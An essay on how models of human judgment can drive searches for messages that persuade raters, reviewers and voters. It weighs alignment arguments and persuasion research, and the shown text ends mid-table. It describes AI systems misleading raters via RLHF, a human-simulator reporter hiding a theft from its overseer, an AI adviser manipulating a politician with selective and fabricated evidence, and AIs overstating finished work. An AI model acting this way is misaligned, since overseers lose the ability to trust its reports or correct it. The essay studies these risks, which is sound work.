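# Models of human judgment as tools for persuading overseers

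## What a model of human judgment is and how a search uses it

A judgment model is any model that predicts how a person will judge, choose or change opinion after seeing a given input. AI developers build such models because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and a reasonably accurate model can score thousands of messages that no person has read. Anyone who wants an audience's approval can also use a model of that audience, by having a computer generate many messages and keep the ones most likely to win the audience over. Nothing in this procedure requires the messages to be true or good.

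The stakes are highest when the audience is an overseer, meaning a person or group whose judgment decides what an AI system or its user may do or gain. Overseers include raters, who score AI outputs so that companies can train and test the systems, reviewers, who decide which research a journal or conference accepts, and voters, whose opinions decide elections and the policies that follow. Their judgments take effect whether or not they are correct. A rater may be paid and have three minutes for the task, a reviewer has expertise and a deadline, and a voter need not read anything.

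### Reward models, simulated respondents and cognitive models

A reward model learns from human ratings. Raters usually see two responses to one prompt and say which is better, because comparing is often easier and more reliable than giving marks, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The standard way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response A has a score r(A), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

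P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers build the model. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. This is logistic regression on score differences. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, because only the differences matter, so a score doesn't measure absolute quality.

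The Bradley–Terry formula began as a way of matching players in games, so it isn't obvious why it should suit essays and computer code. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines this question and stresses order consistency, meaning that scores used to choose among responses need only put them in the right order. Even the order can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists assumptions of Bradley–Terry that are often violated in practice, including that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which rater is answering. If half the raters love bullet points and the other half hate them, the fitted model describes a rater who is indifferent to them, which may not match any actual rater.

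A reward model ordinarily scores a reply by how well raters will like it, but it can instead be trained to score how well the reply will persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had adults in the United Kingdom state their agreement with a political claim before and after talking to a chatbot about it. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reward model that predicts how far a participant's belief will move at each turn, given the conversation up to that point.

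A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person, or kind of person, would. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) shows the usual set-up. In the original experiment, people stated a belief, saw what others believed about the same statement, and could then revise their own. The researchers replayed the experiment from each participant's point of view. They gave a language model the participant's demographic details, scores on the "Big Five" personality traits and exactly the material the participant had seen, and called the result a digital twin. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a more commercial version, the digital focus group, which tests messages on simulated members of a population before any real member sees them. Simulated respondents are attractive because they can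 answer questions on which nobody has yet collected ratings.

Cognitive models come from psychology and economics, and they are much smaller: an equation with a few parameters for how people turn evidence into beliefs or choices. One that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use is Grether's α–β model. Written in odds, it is

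posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is 20% likely to be guilty, then hears testimony that is eight times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if not. Bayes' rule gives 67%. A judge who under-reacts to the evidence, with β at 0.5, arrives at 41%, and one who underweights the starting odds, with α at 0.5, arrives at 80%. Cheng and colleagues estimated these parameters from real verdicts at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, over 446 sessions and 56,623 cases, and then prompted language models to follow the fitted equation. This combines two kinds of model, because the language model is a simulated respondent that follows a cognitive model.

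### Choosing among candidates, or training the generator

A search generates or adjusts many candidate messages and keeps those that a judgment model scores highest. In the simplest search, best-of-n selection, a generator (usually a language model) produces n candidates for the same prompt, the judgment model scores each one, and the user sends the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in live conversations, generating at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sending the one with the largest predicted effect on belief.

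Reinforcement learning uses the same scores to change the generator itself. Over many rounds, the generator produces messages, the judgment model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring messages more probable. Cheng and colleagues trained small language models this way to play prosecutors before simulated courts. In a test where the audience was again a language model, the models trained against courts with a variety of updating rules shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more on average than those trained only against Bayesian courts.

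Researchers compare the two methods using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of messages has moved from the generator's original output. For best-of-n selection the conventional figure is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.6 for 12 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. Reaching a divergence of 20 by selection would take about 1.3 billion candidates per message, whereas training can in principle move the generator that far for all later messages. Selection also requires running the judgment model for every message, while a trained generator keeps the effect in its weights and no longer needs the judgment model.

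### Model error and human error

Three quantities are easy to run together. Let Q be the quality of a message, in whatever sense matters: the answer is correct, the research is sound. Let H be the judgment a person would in fact give it, and M the judgment that the model predicts. Then

M − Q = (M − H) + (H − Q).

The gap M − H is model error, meaning the model mispredicts the person's judgment, and the gap H − Q is human error, meaning the person's judgment is itself wrong.

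Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment with separate sources for Q, H and M. One of their tasks asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers, which supplied Q. Evaluators with three minutes per question supplied H, and a reward model trained on human ratings supplied M. They also list known reasons why H differs from Q. Overloaded people take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

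For a reviewer, Q is roughly whether the paper's claims hold up, which may become clear over time. Q is harder to define for a voter. The nearest equivalent is the change of opinion that the true content of a message would justify, which has no agreed measure.

As the judgment model improves, M moves towards H and model error shrinks. Much of a search against a poor model is wasted on the model's quirks, and the search may return text that scores well but strikes a real reader as odd. A perfect model closes the first gap, between M and H, but leaves the second, so the search optimizes human judgment itself, including its weaknesses.

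Many experiments on searching against reward models cannot show this second gap. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the human, trained much smaller models on its preferences, and then used the large model to score what a search against the small models found. This design works well for studying model error, but it sets human error to zero by definition.

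### How much a search gains

Under normal distributions the gain from best-of-n selection has a short formula. Suppose the real effects of the candidate messages have standard deviation σ, and the predicted effects correlate with them at ρ. The real effect of a message is then its average, plus ρσ times its standardized prediction, plus noise unrelated to the prediction. Pick the message with the highest prediction. The noise averages out to zero, because nothing in the selection depended on it, and what remains is

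expected gain = ρ σ m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the general result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. For m(n), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a handy expression, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, good for samples from two to 100 million. It yields 1.63 for 12 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million.

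The natural measure of persuasion is the persuasive effect, the average change in stated opinion relative to a control group, in percentage points. If σ is 3 points, the gains over an average message are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | 12 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.9 | 4.4 points | 8.8 points | 13.1 points |

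In this formula, the gain grows linearly with accuracy but very slowly with the number of candidates. With 12 candidates, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the gain about as much as keeping ρ at 0.3 and raising the number of candidates to a million. A cleverer method could not gain much more at the same divergence. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when effects are normally distributed, no method can gain more than σ√(2K) at divergence K, even with perfect knowledge of the effects. At the divergence produced by choosing the best of 1,000 candidates, this limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-n selection with perfect prediction already gains 3.24σ.

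They also prove that the amount of data limits the attainable gain, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the model. Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results fit that curve closely. Taken at face value, the rule implies that this 500-fold increase in data raises the limit by about 40%.

A spread of 3 points is generous for political advertisements. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. After allowing for sampling noise, they estimated the standard deviation of the true effects on vote choice at 0.5 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 in the presidential race. For the 2018 races it was 1.4; the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns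 Persuade Voters* corrects the published figure of 1.5. Using a very accurate model to choose the best of 12 advertisements gains 2.1 points if σ is 1.4 and 0.4 points if σ is 0.3. These gains are small, but the average advertisement moved vote choice by only 2.3 points in the 2018 races and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race.

The spread among candidates also depends on the model that writes them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection increased persuasiveness less for commercial models than for open ones. They suggest that heavily trained commercial models may give more uniform replies, which leaves a judgment model less to choose between.

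The gains so far are in H, the judgment, rather than Q, the quality. Suppose H = Q + B, where B is a bias independent of quality, such as a liking for confident prose, and has the same variance as Q. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives the correlation between a true value and a noisy measure of it, which here is 1/√2, or 0.71. Human judgment in this example is therefore a decent guide to quality. Suppose also that prediction is perfect, so M = H, and that the spread of H is still 3 points. The best of 12 gains 4.9 points of judgment, and by symmetry half of that is quality and half is bias. The best of 1,000 gains 9.7 points, of which 4.9 are bias.

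The gain splits evenly between quality and bias however accurate the model is, provided its errors are unrelated to both Q and B. Going from ρ = 0.3 to ρ = 0.9 triples the gains in both quality and bias. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the bias does. A reader who gets a somewhat better answer in needlessly confident prose has lost little, while a voter moved 4 points by something other than the merits has perhaps lost more. The even split also depends on Q and B having equal variances. If B has three times the variance of Q, three quarters of the gain is bias. If bias and quality are strongly negatively correlated, so that the worst messages are the most flattering, selection can lower quality while raising approval.

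This analysis assumes a normal distribution and, especially, that the prediction is as good for extreme messages as for ordinary ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which the prediction fails badly at the extreme. A generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with probability 0.02, and has quality 0.4, but it triggers a spurious feature in the reward model and so gets the highest score. Across the generator's ordinary output, the scores still correlate strongly with quality, at 0.88. Yet average quality, which starts at 0.74, rises to 0.84 with the best of four candidates and then falls to 0.47 with the best of 100, because a sample that large usually includes the rare bad output, which is then selected.

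Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall in practice. When they used a reward model to select among candidate answers to school-level mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a case of the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring candidate is disproportionately likely to be one the model has overrated. It uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where further selection stops helping.

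Staying close to the original generator works as a precaution when the overrated outputs are rare, but not when they are common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a five-output calculation in which the reward model's largest error is on an output that the generator already produces often. Even a tightly limited adjustment of the generator cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the predicted reward reaches 0.87.

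### Reasons and manipulation

A message can change someone's mind without wronging them. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" to mean any influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, through reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. To tell persuasion by reasons from manipulation, they borrow a test from earlier writers based on how the person sees the change afterwards. People who changed their minds for reasons understand why and stand by the new belief, whereas people who learn they were manipulated feel used.

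In the worked example, rational persuasion raises H through Q, while manipulation raises it through B. Most persuasion experiments can't distinguish the two because they record only H. They instruct a person or an AI system to change a participant's opinion by any combination of means, then measure how far the opinion moved. *I understand your perspective* (2026) makes the related criticism that many studies of language models test whether the models' messages persuade people, but few explain why.

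Better measurement would help only up to a point. Hackenburg and colleagues went further than most. They randomly assigned the AI one of eight prompts, including ones for storytelling, moral reframing and supplying facts, and checked 466,769 of its factual claims. But a story can be honest, and a list of true facts can mislead. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as an example of why there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

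Raters are the easier case because, for many of their tasks, someone can establish the right answer independently, as Wen and colleagues did. An experimenter can then count how often raters approve a wrong answer. That count measures human error, not manipulation, because a rater can approve a wrong answer either when the argument for it concealed something or when the argument was open but contained a mistake that is hard to spot in three minutes.

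## The case that an accurate model of overseers is dangerous

Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think that correcting a judgment model's mispredictions of people would bring a worse problem. In their view, a search for outputs that score well under an accurate model would exploit human errors instead of the model's, and overseers are unlikely to notice their own mistakes.

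*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an early statement of the worry. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search for whatever will win his vote. Neither method helps Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether he has reached the right answer. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and the goals they stand in for, such as less crime.

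### Approval as a test

People learn less from approving a design if its designer knew what they would approve. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine engineers who want a very capable AI system to design mass transit for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it on invented city data and read the output. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city.

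Kumar and Garrabrant answer that it depends on whether the system models people. A system without such a model can't easily aim at approval directly, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good. If the system does model people, its design will partly reflect what makes transit work and partly what reviewers like, and the reviewers can't separate the two because their own judgment is their only measure. Modelling people also makes the audit less independent by raising the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, meaning that you can infer more about one from the other.

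Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. Now suppose another system also produces good designs half the time, but uses a model of the reviewers to choose its bad ones, and they approve 90% of those too. An approved design now has a 50% chance of being good, the same as an unreviewed one, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

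How far this happens depends on the task. Kumar and Garrabrant expect such a system to fool people to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good designs. The difference in difficulty is presumably greater for a thirty-year passenger forecast than for a timetable.

Some of the problem remains even if the system knows nothing about people. When engineers reject flawed designs and debug the system, they select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system that models people can optimize against them as it works. But it may not be much weaker. By the formula for best-of-n selection, if the candidates are equally varied, choosing the best of 12 versions by real human judgment gains as much approval as choosing the best of a million with a model whose predictions correlate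 with that judgment at 0.33.

Their other main argument concerns mistakes in construction. Engineers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so designs near the intended one need to be safe too. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which errors an inspector will overlook could either point them out or hide them. This closeness also makes inspection harder, because an inspector would expect to find a detailed model of human psychology in a system meant to satisfy people, whereas the same model would be alarming in a system built for physics.

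Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard any of this as decisive. They admit that a system with no model of people may be hard to put to use, and other researchers reply that oversight needs such models. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and they want more work on safe systems that do without information about people.

### The human simulator

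A judgment model can also arise in a system whose developers were trying to train it to be honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's security devices, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The AI includes a predictor, which takes the current footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge samples of this predicted footage, a judgment model learns to predict their verdicts, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage the judgment model scores highly. Actions that keep the diamond safe score well, but so do actions that let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a diamond.

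More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat any set of sensors, leaving the owner in a permanent contest with the vault's own AI. They would rather ask the AI what happened. To predict the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. They therefore add a reporter, which reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

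Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that. If the thief has fooled the camera completely, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

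The simulator and the translator fit the training data equally well. Let z be the truth about the diamond as the predictor represents it, v what the labeller sees, and h(v) what the labeller concludes, which is used as the label. The simulator outputs h(v), so it matches every label by construction. The translator outputs z, which also matches every label because the developers kept only cases in which people get the answer right, where h(v) = z. The two differ only where h(v) ≠ z, and the developers had to leave those cases out because nobody could label them reliably.

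Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they make training favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose 100 labels out of 10,000 are wrong because the footage misled the labellers. The simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator answers those cases correctly and loses marks. This holds only for mistakes that follow a pattern, since a simulator can't predict random errors such as misclicks. Wen and colleagues' list of human shortcuts, such as approving answers that are assertive or long, suggests that many mistakes do follow a pattern. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside and argue from the case of perfect labels, where they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

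They then look for repairs through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits number 9 while a watcher thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this watcher gets the answer wrong in training. But a reporter that imitates a perfectly thorough watcher, who checks all hundred, gets it right and still misses a later attack based on physics that no human knows.

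AI assistants might teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues answer that training such assistants could take far more computation than training the vault's AI did. However much the assistants teach, a model that simulates the best-informed person still fits the labels.

Other fixes penalize the simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity may not rule it out, even though it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The size of that model depends only on the human, while the translator may have to grow as the predictor gets larger and its concepts become less like human ones. A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to this too, but couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training data would make the penalty work.

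The breaker wins this game with a single possible case, however unlikely, so the game doesn't show how often real training would produce a simulator. Christiano put the chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The argument does show that a reporter's perfect record on questions people can check is weak evidence that it answers honestly when they can't.

### Cheap feedback and expensive feedback

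In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argues that it costs less to measure whether an AI persuaded someone than whether its explanation was correct. A developer can ask people whether they were persuaded, but needs an expert in the subject to check the explanation. Barnes calculates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations between people and an AI. If an expert charges $100 for an hour-long check, the same amount buys one million checks. At Barnes's price of about $3.33 per conversation, the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to build their reward model would cost about $190,000.

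The 30-to-one ratio may matter less than it seems. If Aouad and colleagues' rule about data held for both kinds of feedback, 30 million examples would raise the attainable gain only about 12% above what one million would allow. The asymmetry is more serious where money can't buy the check. A commenter on Barnes's essay gives the extreme case of philosophy, where it is as easy as anywhere to ask people whether an argument persuaded them, but there is little agreement on what would make the argument correct.

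Barnes expects companies that train on unfiltered customer feedback to end up with systems that tell customers what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions, even if nobody wants a persuasive system. She has doubts about the training signal, though, because what people say just after a conversation may not be what they really believe, and it may not last. Follow-up surveys can measure lasting change, but survey data is harder to collect in bulk.

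Her forecasts were modest. She counted an AI as capable of "highly competent persuasion" if it had about an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source for the next few days, even after that person was warned it might be lying. She gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce this at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 30% chance to an assistant that earns trust by being right where users can check, so that they also rely on it where they can't. She called these numbers "very made-up", and judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard alignment failures.

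### The trusted adviser

Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a forum essay about AI in government, centres on an assistant of this kind. Rushing argues that a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right for months has good reason to believe it, and that colleagues who stop to check everything will fall behind. People tend to picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch, which Rushing thinks is misleading because buyers expect a pitch and discount it.

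In Rushing's main example, an AI tries to convince a politician it advises that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The evidence builds up over a month, mixed in with correct advice on other matters. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank finds his foreign policy suggestions consistently misguided, and constituents write in about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the worst counterarguments available. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million of emergency repairs. Rushing doubts that AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks it won't need to, because an accusation against a colleague is the kind of surprising claim politicians hear all the time.

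Rushing suspects that this sort of persuasion often needs no explicit lies, only a choice of which evidence to highlight. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much that choice could matter. Suppose there are ten independent facts that each double the odds that the accusation is true, and ten that each halve them. Together, the twenty facts leave even odds unchanged. A politician who starts at even odds, sees only five of the incriminating facts and takes them for a fair sample arrives at odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. A politician who suspected the selection would discount it, so the effect depends heavily on trust. A good model of the politician would increase the effect by predicting which five facts would be most persuasive. A fact-checker would find all five true, and Jones and Bergen leave it as an empirical question whether the distinction between rational and manipulative persuasion is tenable.

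Rushing concedes that the essay doesn't defend this point strongly, and the example relies on fabrication, since AI invented the think tank report and wrote some of the constituents' emails. The claim about access has stronger support. In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI on the Pentagon's network.

Democracies have long survived government advisers with their own agendas. Rushing argues that these advisers found it hard to influence many decision-makers, who still did nearly all the thinking about whom to believe. An AI that summarizes documents for a politician, and for everyone the politician consults, would weaken both protections. A rival AI could expose a lie in the summaries only if it had the access and inclination to do so. Even then, the politician might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary AI mistake.

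### What the arguments assume

All four arguments assume that a judgment model, or a part of an AI with the same function, is accurate enough to use. Barnes defends this assumption most directly, by pointing to the supply of data. Kumar and Garrabrant use a highly accurate model of approval as their example without arguing that anyone can build one. They do argue that AI trained on human text and video is more likely to develop a model of people than AI trained in an artificial environment. In Christiano and colleagues' argument, training makes the simulator accurate because mispredicting the labellers would lower its score. But this guarantees accuracy only on cases like those in training, and the simulator might mispredict people's reactions to something far stranger. Rushing's argument requires the least accuracy, because the overseers are persuaded mostly by a record of good advice.

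For an accurate model of overseers to be dangerous, messages that work on the model must also work on people. Kumar and Garrabrant assume this, as do Christiano and colleagues, since their examples suppose that the model describes the overseers correctly. Barnes can partly defend the assumption, because her training signal comes from real people after real conversations. Rushing argues that people will believe a useful AI, but this is a claim about trust and doesn't depend on testing messages on a model first. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports research from the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants, in which frontier models achieved persuasion gains of 12 to 16 percentage points. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but it doesn't show how much a judgment model adds.

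Finally, something has to direct the system towards approval at the expense of truth. Barnes names people with a motive, including advertisers and governments, and adds the pressure from customer feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant point to overfitting to approval and to bugs. Christiano and colleagues point to the labels and to the search for footage that looks good. Rushing's essay explicitly assumes an AI that is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because someone, such as a foreign state, has corrupted its training. A reader who thinks such an AI is unlikely could accept the rest of the essay without being very worried.

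Everyday use provides some evidence of a training pressure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, which are presumably the hardest for raters to check. But the essay reports its author's own experience, and an AI could pick up these habits without modeling its raters, simply because training rewarded confident summaries.

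## The case that people resist what works on models of them

Some psychologists and political scientists doubt that messages chosen with a model of people would persuade real people, or expect the effect to be too small to matter. People may distrust whoever is trying to persuade them or never read the message, and in both cases a model built on data from attentive volunteers would overestimate the message's effect. Even a perfect model would help little if competent messages all work about equally well, or if opponents use the same method to argue the other side.

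### Checking the speaker

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, and that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues, gives an evolutionary explanation. Humans depend massively on what others tell them, which exposes them to errors and lies. If listeners regularly lost out by believing what they heard, communication would stop being worth their while. The paper therefore proposes that people have a set of mental mechanisms for filtering what they hear. According to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, these mechanisms check whether the speaker shares the listener's interests, has shown competence and has a reputation for honesty, and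 whether the argument makes sense.

On this account, a campaign is at a disadvantage from the start because voters know it wants their votes. Experiments with chatbots support this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy positions on which AI had already proved especially persuasive, and found that telling people the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. One version of the notice included the chatbot's instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helps people resist. But if a notice makes people more resistant, they weren't fully on guard without it.

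People may even be less guarded when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants believed they were chatting with either an AI or another person, although a language model wrote all the replies. They argued back less against the supposed AI, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and few people have much reason to guard their views on that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. These findings count less against Mercier's view than they seem to, because vigilance responds to a speaker's interests and the label "AI" doesn't reveal any.

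A persuader can also fake the cues that vigilance relies on. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write for accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, among others, and ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. People on that forum ask for counterarguments, so they were a receptive audience, but the false identities would have helped anywhere. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier raises a broader objection. It accepts that people are discerning but disputes that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

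An accurate model of human judgment would also predict people's vigilance. If readers distrust pushy messages, the model gives those messages low scores and the search discards them. Vigilance therefore protects people mainly when they are more on guard than the people whose judgments were used to train the model, for instance because they know that a search chose the message.

Raters get the least help from considering who wrote an answer. They often compare two answers that both come from an AI, so a general distrust of AI doesn't affect which one they choose. They can still ask whether the argument makes sense, but that is hard to do in three minutes on an unfamiliar subject. Similarly, reviewers can't use reputation as a guide when a conference hides the authors' names.

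### Getting people to read

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay participants to sit through the message.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful but small for a technology that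 writes arguments almost for free, presumably because most of the remaining cost is in finding people who will listen.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer for long, fact-heavy conversations and trust the AI as a source by default, and Tadepalli takes their willingness to take part as a sign that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. A canvasser at the door has none of these advantages. In one campaign Tadepalli mentions from the 2026 American midterms, texting chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they contacted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 14 points, about the average effect of AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been 0.2 points.

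Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. Kalla gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

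This result helps to distinguish the effects of attention from those of vigilance. If people protected themselves mainly through vigilance, by discounting speakers with an agenda, hiding the agenda should have helped the chatbot, yet the open attempt worked far better. A likelier explanation is that people were rarely exposed to the hidden attempt, since they don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is also weak evidence against Rushing's story of an AI adviser who gradually wins over a politician, because the politician in that story keeps asking the AI about exactly the matters on which it wants to mislead.

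*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages vary more in reach than in persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. So a campaign gains more from reach than from better arguments. But this could also help someone with a judgment model. People choose whether to open, finish and share a message, and a model can be built to predict those choices. If reach varies so much, searching for messages that people will share could achieve more than searching for messages that will convince them. How much it could achieve depends on how far reach is determined by wording rather than by luck, money and the size of the sender's following.

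None of this protects an overseer whose job is to read. A rater opens every answer, and a reviewer has agreed to read the paper. They may pay little attention, but that makes errors easier to miss. They also don't benefit from persuasion fading over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, mostly about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline may help a voter who is months away from an election, but a rater enters a score within minutes.

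### Small differences between messages

Even if people read the message and don't discount it, a search achieves little when the candidate messages are about equally persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The better option typically had a slight advantage, with a correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and how far people were persuaded. The advantage was also unreliable, because the plausible range of results for the next study usually included the other option being more persuasive. Specifying the circumstances in more detail didn't change these findings.

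The formula for best-of-n selection is gain = ρσm(n). The correlation ρ can't exceed 1, so the average gain can't exceed σm(n), however good the model is. The table applies this limit to the spreads that Hewitt and colleagues estimated for campaign advertisements, with both spreads and limits in percentage points of vote choice.

| Races | Average effect | Spread σ | Most that 12 candidates can gain | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
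|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
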